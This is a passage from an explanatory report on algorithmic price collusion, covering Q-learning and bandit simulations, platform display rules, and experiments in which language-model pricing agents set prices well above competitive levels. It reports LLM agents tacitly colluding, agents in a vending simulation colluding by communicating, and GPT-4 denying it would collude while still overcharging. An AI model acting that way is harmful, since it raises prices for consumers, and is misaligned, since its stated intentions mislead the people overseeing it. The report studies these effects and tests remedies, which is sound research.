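The demand-fitting sellers in the previous section follow rules simple enough that mathematicians can prove where their prices end up. Programs that learn by trial and error are harder to analyse because each one changes the market the others are learning about, so researchers mostly let them compete in a simulated market and record the prices.

The researcher writes a demand formula that turns the sellers' prices into sales, and gives each seller a pricing program that receives only its own profits and perhaps its rivals' past prices. The programs then set prices for thousands or millions of periods. The researcher can change one feature, such as the noise in sales, and run the market again. Simulations are therefore useful for finding what causes high prices in a given market, but they are poor evidence of how many real markets work that way.

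### How Q-learning chooses a price

A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, one for each price in each situation. In the best-known simulation of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two sellers choose from 15 prices, and a situation is the pair of prices they charged in the previous period. Each program therefore keeps 3,375 scores, 15 for each of the 225 situations. A score estimates the total profit if the program charges that price now and its best-scoring prices afterwards, with each period's profit counting 95% as much as the previous period's.

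In every period, the program does the following:

1. Find the row of the table for last period's two prices.
2. Charge the price with the highest score in that row or, with some probability, a price picked at random. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, this probability starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.
3. Record the profit and the new pair of prices.
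4. Update the score of the price just charged, and no other:

new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, which earns each of them 0.323 a period. With future profit discounted by 5% a period, earning that forever is worth 0.323/0.05, so the score for staying at 1.78 is about 6.46. One program then tries 1.62, which has a score of 6.40, and earns 0.355 that period. If the best score after the cut is only 6.00, because the rival tends to cut its price in response, the score for 1.62 becomes 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 5.70) = 6.35, where 5.70 is the discounted value of 6.00. The cut raised immediate profit but its score fell, so the program keeps charging 1.78. The table of scores contains no description of the rival, whose behavior affects the program's choices only through the scores of later situations.

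### Prices well above the competitive level

In this market, each shopper buys one of the two products or nothing, and the unit cost is 1. Demand follows the logit model used in the Boston rent simulation. Profit and consumer surplus below are per potential shopper.

| Price at both sellers | Shoppers who buy | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 94% | 0.223 | 0.715 |
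| 1.78 | 83% | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 73% | 0.337 | 0.327 |

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and random exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions of each. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took between 400,000 and several million periods. The profit gain is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations, and was 85% in the setting they studied most closely.

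The profit gain overstates how far prices rise, because profit changes little near its peak. At a price of 1.78, a common outcome, sellers collect 87% of the possible profit gain, although the price has risen only 68% of the way to the monopoly price. Consumers lose 38% of their surplus, compared with 54% at the monopoly price.

Adding sellers weakens the effect but does not remove it. The average gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random.

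### Is the price war a punishment?

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs punished undercutting. After the programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned. Cutting the price from 1.78 to about 1.6 raises that seller's profit from 0.323 to about 0.355 for one period. In the next period the other program typically cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54, and the two prices climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more in the price war than it had gained from its cut.

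Two further results suggested that the programs punished price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price, which would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point. When the programs could not remember past prices, or gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell close to the competitive level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and obtained the same price wars. The single forced price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then ran tests that a real punishment strategy should pass.

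- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other program responded with a price cut, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction to price rises.
- They matched each program with a scripted seller that kept its price high until someone undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it and lost its cooperation for good.
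- They traced where prices went from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same prices, so a return to high prices would follow any disturbance at all. Tables filled with random scores also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though more slowly.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each program's partner, including plans that keep undercutting. It earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy.

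On this account, prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found a profitable way to undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a related, earlier objection from Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who argued that strategies that are neither punishments nor best responses can produce the same pattern of price war and recovery, and that a proper test therefore has to check every possible deviation.

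The two studies differ on how much more profit the programs could have earned. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each program played a best response to the other, and that programs gave up only 0.2% of available profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found mutual best responses in one pair out of 1,024. They interpret the earlier calculation as covering only single-step price changes. Their main population also trained for a fixed 2 million periods instead of until strategies were stable. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. The gap remained, but five pairs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

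The dispute matters little for shoppers, since both studies find prices about two thirds of the way to the monopoly level. It matters more for remedies, because a rule against threats would not address high prices that don't depend on threats.

### High prices from out-of-date scores

Programs that cannot punish can also overcharge. Suppose the two shops from the start of the report have a unit cost of 4 and can charge only 8 or 12. The table shows one shop's daily profit.

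| | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges 8 | 120 | 200 |
| Shop charges 12 | 0 | 160 |

Each shop earns more by charging 8 than 12, whatever its rival charges, yet both earn more if both charge 12 than if both charge 8. If both programs now charge 12, and each last tried 8 when its rival was also charging 8, then each has a score of 160 for 12 and 120 for 8, so it stays at 12. The score for 8 is out of date, because charging 8 against a rival at 12 would earn 200. The program doesn't correct that score because it updates only the score for the price it charges.

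Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared such programs with ones that update every score in every period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's latest price. In the example, this would raise the score for 8 to 200 at once, and both shops would end up charging 8. Hartline (2026) reports in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that full updating led to competitive prices and partial updating to higher ones, among programs that had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Abada and Lambin also traced seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration.

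Calvano and colleagues had found roughly competitive prices in their own programs without memory. Their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, attributes the difference to exploration. A program can explore mechanically if its starting scores are unrealistically high. Each price it tries then earns less than its score implied, so the score drops and the program moves on to another price, until it finds one whose score stays the highest. After that it stops exploring. Programs that explore at random keep returning to low prices for a long time, which updates the old scores. Calvano and colleagues maintain that, with random exploration, programs that update one score at a time learn genuine collusion.

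Banchio and Mantegazza describe "spontaneous coupling", in which the errors in two programs' scores become correlated because both programs learn from the same joint history of prices. This correlation keeps prices high without any threat of retaliation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that some learning programs may come to charge high prices in a wide range of situations because high prices were profitable in the situations they encountered. A rival could then undercut them without retaliation. The paper also warns that programs may still be changing their strategies while prices look stable, so a researcher who stops a simulation too early will misjudge what the programs have learned.

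### Bandits: how noise keeps prices competitive

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers: Algorithmic Collusion*, isolated the effect of noise. Their sellers use a bandit algorithm, which keeps trying prices and favours those that have paid best. It ignores rivals entirely. For each price, the program computes

index = average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times it has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for prices with few trials, so a neglected price eventually gets another chance. A single seller whose demand never changes will find its best price this way, without assuming any shape for the demand curve. The main simulations used a refined version of the rule that also allows for how much each price's profit varies.

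Each of the two sellers had sales of 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price) and no unit cost. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80, which lowers consumer surplus by 56%. The sellers' pricing programs chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 for 2 million periods, and Hansen and colleagues analyzed the last 1,000. The researchers varied only the random error in the profit that each program observed. The error was at most 0.1 in either direction in the quietest markets and at most 10 in the noisiest, about 70 times the competitive profit of 0.144.

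When profits were very noisy, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price. Prices rose as the noise fell, and in the least noisy markets they were indistinguishable from the monopoly price. A single owner of both products, using the same algorithm, reached 0.80 at every noise level. Noise therefore affected prices because two separate programs were learning at once.

The two shops that charge 8 or 12 show why. Assume that profits contain no noise and that the bonus is on the same scale as profits. Each program begins by trying each price once. Suppose that one shop charges 8 and the other 12 on the first day, and that they swap on the second. Both programs have then recorded a profit of 200 at 8 and 0 at 12. Since the same record always leads to the same choice, the shops charge identical prices from the third day on. Each shop now earns 120 when both charge 8 and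 160 when both charge 12. The average for 8 falls toward 120, the average for 12 rises toward 160, and eventually both shops charge 12 on almost every day. If the shops match prices on the first two days, they reach the same outcome sooner. Hansen and colleagues prove this for any market with two prices and profits ordered in this way.

When demand has little noise, the two shops' price tests move together. If random swings in demand give the shops different sales records, they switch prices on different days and their tests become independent. A shop that tries 8 alone earns 200, and a shop that tries 12 alone earns nothing, so both programs learn that 8 earns more. This is the omitted-rival bias from the previous section, and it arises even though the programs don't fit a demand line.

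Hansen and colleagues confirmed the explanation by controlling the correlation directly. When each program picked a random price in 1% of periods and otherwise charged the price with the best average, prices were competitive at every noise level. Prices rose to the monopoly level, again regardless of noise, when one seller simply matched the other's price in real time. The main result also held for a logit demand curve and for another bandit rule.

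Noise in the sales data hurt the customers of the single seller that fitted a line to demand, but it protects the customers of two competing sellers that use bandit algorithms. Cleaner data therefore do not always lead to better prices for consumers.

Hansen and colleagues looked for the pattern in Amazon prices for 830 popular products in 2014 and 2015, using the variation in new reviews as a stand-in for noise in demand. For the quarter of products with the steadiest flow of reviews, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers than they did for the other products. The two sellers' prices also seemed to move together more, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison fits the theory only loosely, because the researchers did not know the sellers' costs or which sellers used algorithms.

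### Noise that does not stop collusion

Noise affects Q-learning programs that observe their rivals' prices much less than it affects bandits. When Calvano and colleagues let the overall level of demand jump at random every period, the profit gain fell from 85% to 80%, and to 70% with larger jumps. These programs do not need synchronized tests, because each one can respond to the price its rival just charged. Hartline reports that a 2021 study by Calvano and colleagues extended the analysis to sellers who observe the market only with noise, and lists it among studies in which programs learned collusive strategies.

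Zhang (2025), in *Too Noisy to Collude*, asks whether a regulator could deliberately add noise to software that pools competing sellers' data and gives each seller information about the others' demand. The idea borrows from differential privacy, which hides individual records by adding random errors of a chosen size. In Zhang's model, two sellers with linear demand each know their own demand but rely on the shared software for an estimate of the rival's intercept. With the demand used in the previous section (intercept 1, own-price slope 1, rival effect ½), a seller's price is (2 + 0.5 × estimate)/3.75. A correct estimate of 1 gives the competitive price, 0.667. An estimate of 1.2 gives 0.693, and an estimate of 0.8 gives 0.640. Errors in the intercept estimate cancel out in the average price, unlike errors in the slope.

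Sellers in the model then move step by step toward a common high price, each revising its target toward the other's. Noise in the shared estimates slows this process, but too much harms honest sellers and their customers, so Zhang derives limits on how much a regulator could add. The sellers do not learn from sales, and Zhang did not test the model on data, so it supports adding noise to pooled data but does not show how much a real market would need. Zhang also cites a proof by Douglas and colleagues that bandit programs with no randomness always collude, which is consistent with the lockstep argument.

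### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

The most practical objection to the Q-learning results is that the algorithms learn too slowly. Those simulated by Calvano and colleagues needed an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the settings tested. If a period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years, during which costs, products and competitors would all change. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) calls learning in live markets impractical for this reason. It also cites a 2025 survey by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 27% of companies selling repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning, though that label covers much more than Q-learning.

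Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train programs on a computer before using them. They tested such training by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that would still take months at five minutes per period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same swap with learning switched off, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the distance to the monopoly price. A program trained in advance would therefore have little ability to collude with a new partner at first, although it might learn to do so again during use.

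Results also depend on the number of permitted prices and the length of training. With 2 million training periods, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices 64% of the way to the monopoly level when 15 prices were permitted, but only 23% when 200 were. A longer price list spreads the same amount of exploration over far more scores. When Calvano and colleagues used 100 prices and let the programs run until they were stable, sellers still kept 70% of the possible profit gain.

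Collusion can be easier for a learning program when its competitor is simpler. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues matched a Q-learning program with a seller that always undercut its rival's last price by one step. Two Q-learners have trouble learning from each other because each keeps changing. The undercutting rule never changes, so the Q-learner can learn that cutting its price only lowers the other seller's price, and it settles at the monopoly price. Both sellers did better than two Q-learners. In a simulation with five different sellers and demand estimated from shoppers' clicks and purchases on a large online platform, the rule-based seller earned about 9% more than it would have with Q-learning. Since simple undercutting rules are common and Q-learning is rare, this pairing may be a more realistic concern than two Q-learners.

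Better algorithms can also bring prices down. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 proof, apparently by Bichler and colleagues, that a class of bandit algorithms, including Exp3 and multiplicative weights, reaches the competitive price in repeated competition. These two use past profits to set the probability of each price, then draw one at random. Hartline's general argument for random choice is that a rule without randomness is predictable, so in the worst case the market can make each of its choices a bad one.

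Hartline and co-authors propose that regulators require sellers to behave as these better algorithms do. Their test measures swap regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned if it had replaced one of its prices with another each time it charged that price. A shop that keeps charging 12 while its rival charges 12 could have earned 53 more a day at 9.33, so it fails the test. It fails whether it stays at 12 because of a threat or because of an out-of-date score. Regulators can apply the test without access to the software or proof of intent.

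The test needs a lot of varied data. In Hartline's formula, the number of periods required grows with the square of the number of prices, and with the inverse squares of the allowed regret and of the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. For 15 prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, and an allowed regret of 5% of the highest price, these terms alone come to 900 million. The formula gives an upper limit and leaves a constant unspecified, so a real audit might need far less, but a shop that reprices daily could hardly supply enough. The test can also pass sellers it should fail if the auditor does not know their costs. Two shops charging 12 would look perfectly competitive to an auditor who thought their unit cost was 9.33 instead of 4.

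### Platforms that steer shoppers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can change what sellers' programs learn by choosing which products to display. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) first studies a simple rule that shows shoppers only the cheapest few products. The following results apply the paper's theory to the two-seller logit market above, with only the cheaper product on display.

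| Sellers' behaviour | Display | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | Both products | 1.47 | 0.715 |
| Competing | Cheaper one | 1.00 (unit cost) | 1.005 |
| Colluding | Both products | 1.93 | 0.327 |
| Colluding | Cheaper one | 1.80 | 0.291 |

When a platform shows shoppers only some of the products, competing sellers undercut each other to be displayed, and the price falls to unit cost. The lower price makes up for the loss of choice as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. If sellers collude, they take turns being displayed and the price falls only a little, which is not enough to make up for the loss of choice.

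The second rule makes collusion itself harder. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra visibility in later periods unless it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Other sellers then struggle to punish the price cut, so in theory collusion breaks down even among sellers that value the future almost as much as the present.

Johnson and colleagues tried both rules on Q-learning programs. The simple rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to make up for the reduced choice. It was less likely to help when the programs gave heavy weight to future profits. When it did help, consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 35%. The second rule cut prices much further, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. A platform can also profit from such rules, depending on how it earns its money.

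The Foster School of Business's *When AI Algorithms Conspire* summarises research in which a platform that favours revenue when choosing which products to display keeps expensive ones visible, which helps sellers' programs keep prices high. In the same research, showing shoppers more products sometimes left them worse off.

### Sellers that also bid for advertising

Pricing algorithms can lower prices on Amazon, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* (May 2026), which reports on Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025). In the study, Q-learning programs simultaneously set a price and a bid for the sponsored place at the top of the search results. Some simulated shoppers look only at the sponsored product, and the rest compare all the products.

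When all shoppers compare products, the programs charge about 1.70 against a competitive price of 1.47, much as in other Q-learning studies. When enough shoppers look only at the sponsored product, the programs instead charge less than the competitive price. Competing sellers would bid heavily for the sponsored place and pass the cost on to shoppers. Bids only decide who gets the place, so sellers jointly gain by bidding less. The programs drift toward low bids, which lowers their costs by enough to outweigh the pressure to raise prices.

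Zhao and Berman also compare full competition with full collusion on both price and bids. Colluding sellers would bid almost nothing. If every shopper looked only at the sponsored product, colluding sellers would charge about 1.80 with these numbers, the same as a lone seller without advertising costs, and competing sellers would charge about 2.10. Zhao and Berman prove that there is always some share of such shoppers above which the collusive price is lower than the competitive one. They expect learning programs to settle somewhere between the two extremes, and therefore to help shoppers when the share is above that level. The proof covers only the extremes, so this expectation rests on their simulations and on an assumption about where learning programs end up.

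The comparison depends on the benchmark, a competitive price that includes the cost of bidding for position. That price is always at least as high as the competitive price in a market without advertising. By the paper's formulas, even the collusive price never falls below that advertising-free price. The programs therefore undo part of a price increase that the platform's auction caused, and shoppers would do better still if sellers competed on price without paying for position.

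To look for the effect in practice, Zhao and Berman collected results for 2,382 search terms on Amazon from April 2024 to April 2025, covering more than 2 million products. They could not see who used an algorithm, so they counted a seller as using one if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price in its market. By this measure, about 31% did. More algorithm use was associated with higher prices in markets where shoppers look at many products and lower prices where they look at few. However, sellers with the same supplier would also have correlated prices, even if people set them by hand. Knowledge at Wharton describes the result as algorithms pushing prices down, but Zhao and Berman call their Amazon analysis correlational and do not claim causation.

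## Experiments with language-model agents and human participants

The main practical objection to the Q-learning results is that a Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of periods before its prices settle. Language-model agents often need only a few dozen to a few hundred, which weakens that objection. Since 2024, researchers have therefore tested language models in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. In that market, the unit cost is 1 and, with two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

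### What the agent sees and how it chooses a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed the set-up that most later experiments copy. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. A language model remembers nothing between calls, so in every period each agent receives a fresh text containing:

- an instruction to maximize the user's profit in the long run, with a few lines of advice
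- the unit cost, and a price above which no customer would buy
- its own price, sales and profit and its rival's price for each of the last 100 periods
- two short notes, one of plans and one of insights, that it wrote in the previous period

The agent replies with its observations, new versions of the two notes and a price. It never sees the demand formula and is not told that its rival is software. As the only seller, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them each time.

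In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a lone agent no demand formula, and nothing in the set-up made it fit a demand curve. The agent tried prices as high as 5 before settling within 1% of the best price. Its written reasoning read more like a manager's memo than a calculation, and it justified its choice with the textbook rule that marginal revenue should equal marginal cost.

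A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its price. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period and replaced the agent's plan with a different sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plan therefore influences the price, but the effect of a single sentence is small compared with the monopoly margin of 0.93 in this market.

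In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found a simple rule that reproduced how one type of agent used its sales data. The agent saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 periods it stated how often it would charge each price on a list. The rule keeps most of the previous plan, gives more weight to prices that recently earned well, and avoids prices above the current favourite except to try a few slightly higher ones. This cautious trial and error is closer to a bandit algorithm than to estimate-then-optimize.

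Fish and colleagues also tested noisy sales by randomly changing the level of demand in every period, and prices still ended above the competitive level. But the noise was slight: at a price of 1.78, the share of shoppers who buy varies only between about 80% and 85%, much less than sales vary in a small shop. The instructions also warned the agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. None of the experiments described here varies the noise widely enough to tell whether noise protects buyers from language-model agents, as it does from bandit algorithms.

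### GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and the wording of the instructions

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the agent's instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. One also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other mentioned risky or aggressive options for gathering data and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

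With the profitability wording, GPT-4 agents set prices near the monopoly level and sometimes above it, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. With the undercutting wording, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods, and profit is per seller for every 100 potential shoppers.

| Market | Price | Profit per seller |
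|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability wording | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.93 | 33.8 |

The undercutting wording gave GPT-4 no new information. When the researchers asked agents with either set of instructions whether pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. But the wording did change the agents' written plans, which focused on keeping prices steady under the profitability wording and on exploring and undercutting under the undercutting wording.

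In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the profitability wording on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. Its average price was higher than GPT-4's under the undercutting wording, but its profit was lower. If both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run, each would have earned about 32.5, so their prices must have varied a good deal within runs, between runs or both.

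The agents' motive is harder to establish than their prices. Fish and colleagues found that each agent's price moved in the same direction as its rival's previous price, more so under the profitability wording, and they read this as a pattern of reward and punishment. The response was small. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent's next price was about 0.01 lower under the profitability wording and 0.002 lower under the other. A seller that chose the most profitable response to its rival's last price would cut by 0.03 to 0.04 in this market. The regression therefore provides little evidence about threats of punishment, and the experiment that altered the agents' notes is better evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices up.

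### When the rival's price is missing

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the agent at a time. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, charged about the monopoly price. Making them choose from a list of prices, or state probabilities instead of a single price, had little effect. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Agents with both restrictions, which also stated probabilities and updated only every 50 periods, ended with prices 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Each version had five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

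The contrast was sharper in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so the competitive price is roughly the unit cost. Buyers kept 15% of the total gain from trade when both agents saw the full history, and 95% when both saw summaries of their own results.

Hiding the rival's price from only one of two agents also lowered prices in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, which used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Across 10 runs, two fully informed agents charged 1.80 on average, but the average fell to 1.58 when one could not see the other's prices. In a typical run, the uninformed agent stayed at 1.60 and did not follow its rival's attempts to raise prices, so the informed agent undercut it at 1.55.

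Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether it matters that two sellers keep meeting. In their main experiment, a Q-learning table set the prices, and keeping the same partner raised profits. They repeated the comparison with ordinary language models that had no training in the market. Four agents set prices for 500 rounds, each seeing its last 30 rounds, and either kept one partner or were paired at random every round.

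Agents based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 earned more with a fixed partner than with changing partners when the text they were given left out the rival's price. The difference was 38% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit for the 7-billion-parameter version and 55% for the 14-billion one, and agents with a fixed partner earned more in all 16 planned comparisons. Most of the difference arose because agents with changing partners competed away nearly all profit above the competitive level. The smaller model's agents with a fixed partner earned only slightly more than they would have by setting prices at random.

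When the text included the rival's price, the smaller model's result was unstable, with a difference of 22% in ten comparisons and 1% in another ten. Two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, charged high prices whether or not they kept their partners. Leaving out the rival's price does not fully hide it, because sales in this market have no noise and an agent could in principle work out the price from its own sales.

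### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers and the differences between them, running each combination 10 times. They told some agents to value future profit almost as much as current profit and others to consider only the current period. They calculated their percentages for every market relative to the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. With this demand formula, the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so the table compares each market with the competitive price for its own number of sellers.

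| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-term | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two short-term | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient, of different model sizes | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of that size. The five-seller price was the lowest after 1,000 periods, but the sellers had still not converged. Keppo and colleagues conclude that five sellers could not sustain collusion and put their price at 3% above the competitive level. Buyers were still paying 15% more than the five-seller benchmark.

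The explicit instruction to ignore the future lowered prices to the competitive level, while Fish and colleagues' milder sentence about preferring early profit had no effect. GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues used as a check with five runs per setting, responded far more strongly. Two short-term agents charged about 1.05, barely above cost, and two patient ones charged 2.31, more than a cartel that understood the market would charge. At 2.31, each seller earns only about 7% more than under competition, while consumer surplus falls by 84%.

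Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared the cheapest current models of four companies in markets with four sellers. He ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The last column shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

| Four sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% |
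| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% |

In 14 of 20 runs, GPT-5 Nano's prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled, so its negative figure does not mean that it competed. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent posted in its first period, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

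Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Averaged over all combinations, sellers captured 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets with Gemini tended to end with high prices because Gemini opened at the highest price and stopped cutting early. Its partners gained more from this than it did, because they priced a few cents below it and, once prices had settled, it responded to only about one new undercut in five. In the mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator looking for the seller that profits from high prices might therefore identify a different firm from the one that raised them.

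Giving agents different information also has mixed effects. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full history with one that saw a summary. When both could see prices, the market settled near the monopoly price, and the agent with the summary took 66% of the profit by occasionally pricing one step below its rival. These were single runs of 300 periods, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

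Sellers have reasons to adopt such agents even when prices stay low. In ten runs against each of four standard learning algorithms, the agent that updated every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit by undercutting rivals that were still testing prices. An agent with the full history competed against a seller following a simple rule, which was to raise its price one step after a sale and lower it after a day without one. The agent matched that seller's price from the third period on, and by period 21 both had reached the highest permitted price.

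### People in the same role

Collusion among four sellers is unusual in laboratory markets with people. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, paid participants according to the profits of the firms they ran. They found some collusion with two firms, roughly competitive output with three, and no collusion with four or five. By contrast, Lee's four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The comparison is inexact because the human participants chose how much to produce rather than what to charge.

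Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, first circulated in 2021, put people and self-learning algorithms in the same pricing market. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as more sellers used an algorithm. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition only if most sellers used one and the human sellers had little experience.

Normann and Sternberg (2023), in *Human-algorithm interaction*, gave one seller a tit-for-tat program that responded to its rivals' earlier prices. With three sellers, prices were significantly higher than in all-human markets, but with four there was no significant difference. The seller with the program earned less than its human rivals, much as Gemini earned less than the models that priced just below it.

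Fish and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Feinberg and Husted in which human sellers colluded less when future profit counted for less. GPT-4, by contrast, did not change its prices when its instructions favoured early profit.

### Agents that can talk to each other

In all the language-model experiments described so far, sellers could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents in a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. Its agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

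Asking a model whether it will collude is no safeguard against high prices. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a shop into collusion, it answered no and described price-fixing as illegal and unethical. In their market, it still set prices well above the competitive level.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to instruct agents not to collude, but this has worked very unevenly. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05 in three settings and to 1.44 in the fourth, where one agent could not see its rival's prices. At 1.04 a seller earns less than a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep such an instruction voluntarily. Keppo and colleagues add that regulators could hardly verify that a firm was using the instruction.

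Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, using 21 runs for each wording. The profitability wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording, but prices were lower overall. Only 76% of runs with the profitability wording ended above the competitive price, and just 29% of those with the other did. Garra then tested three remedies:

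- A warning in the instructions reduced prices but left some of them above the competitive level.
- Expected damages that reduced the agents' profits brought prices under the profitability wording close to the competitive level and removed the significant gap between the two wordings.
- An additional seller that entered the market at random had the strongest effect. It pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant.

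Language-model agents have also colluded in markets where sellers choose quantities. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sold several products and divided the market between them without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, reproduced that market with models from three companies and tested each remedy for collusion in 90 runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. A public set of rules, enforced by software that monitored market outcomes and imposed penalties, reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%.

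In both comparisons, remedies that change what a seller earns work better than remedies that change what it reads. Both assume that the regulator can recognise an excessive price, but a real authority would have to estimate the competitive price before it could set the damages.

### From the simulated market to a shop

The results depend heavily on the model, and companies replace models quickly, so a test of one model is weak evidence about its successor or about a cheaper model from the same company. GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5.2 both charged prices above the competitive level. Most of the models in Lee's study did too, but by margins that ranged from slight to large.

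The laboratory setup may also explain some of the highest prices. Lee's agents started with no price history and were allowed to set prices from 0 to 5. Every Claude agent opened at 2.50, the midpoint of that range, and every Gemini agent at 3.00, both above the monopoly level. A real shop has an existing price to start from and a manager who would notice if sales collapsed, so its agent seems much less likely to drift to 3.00.

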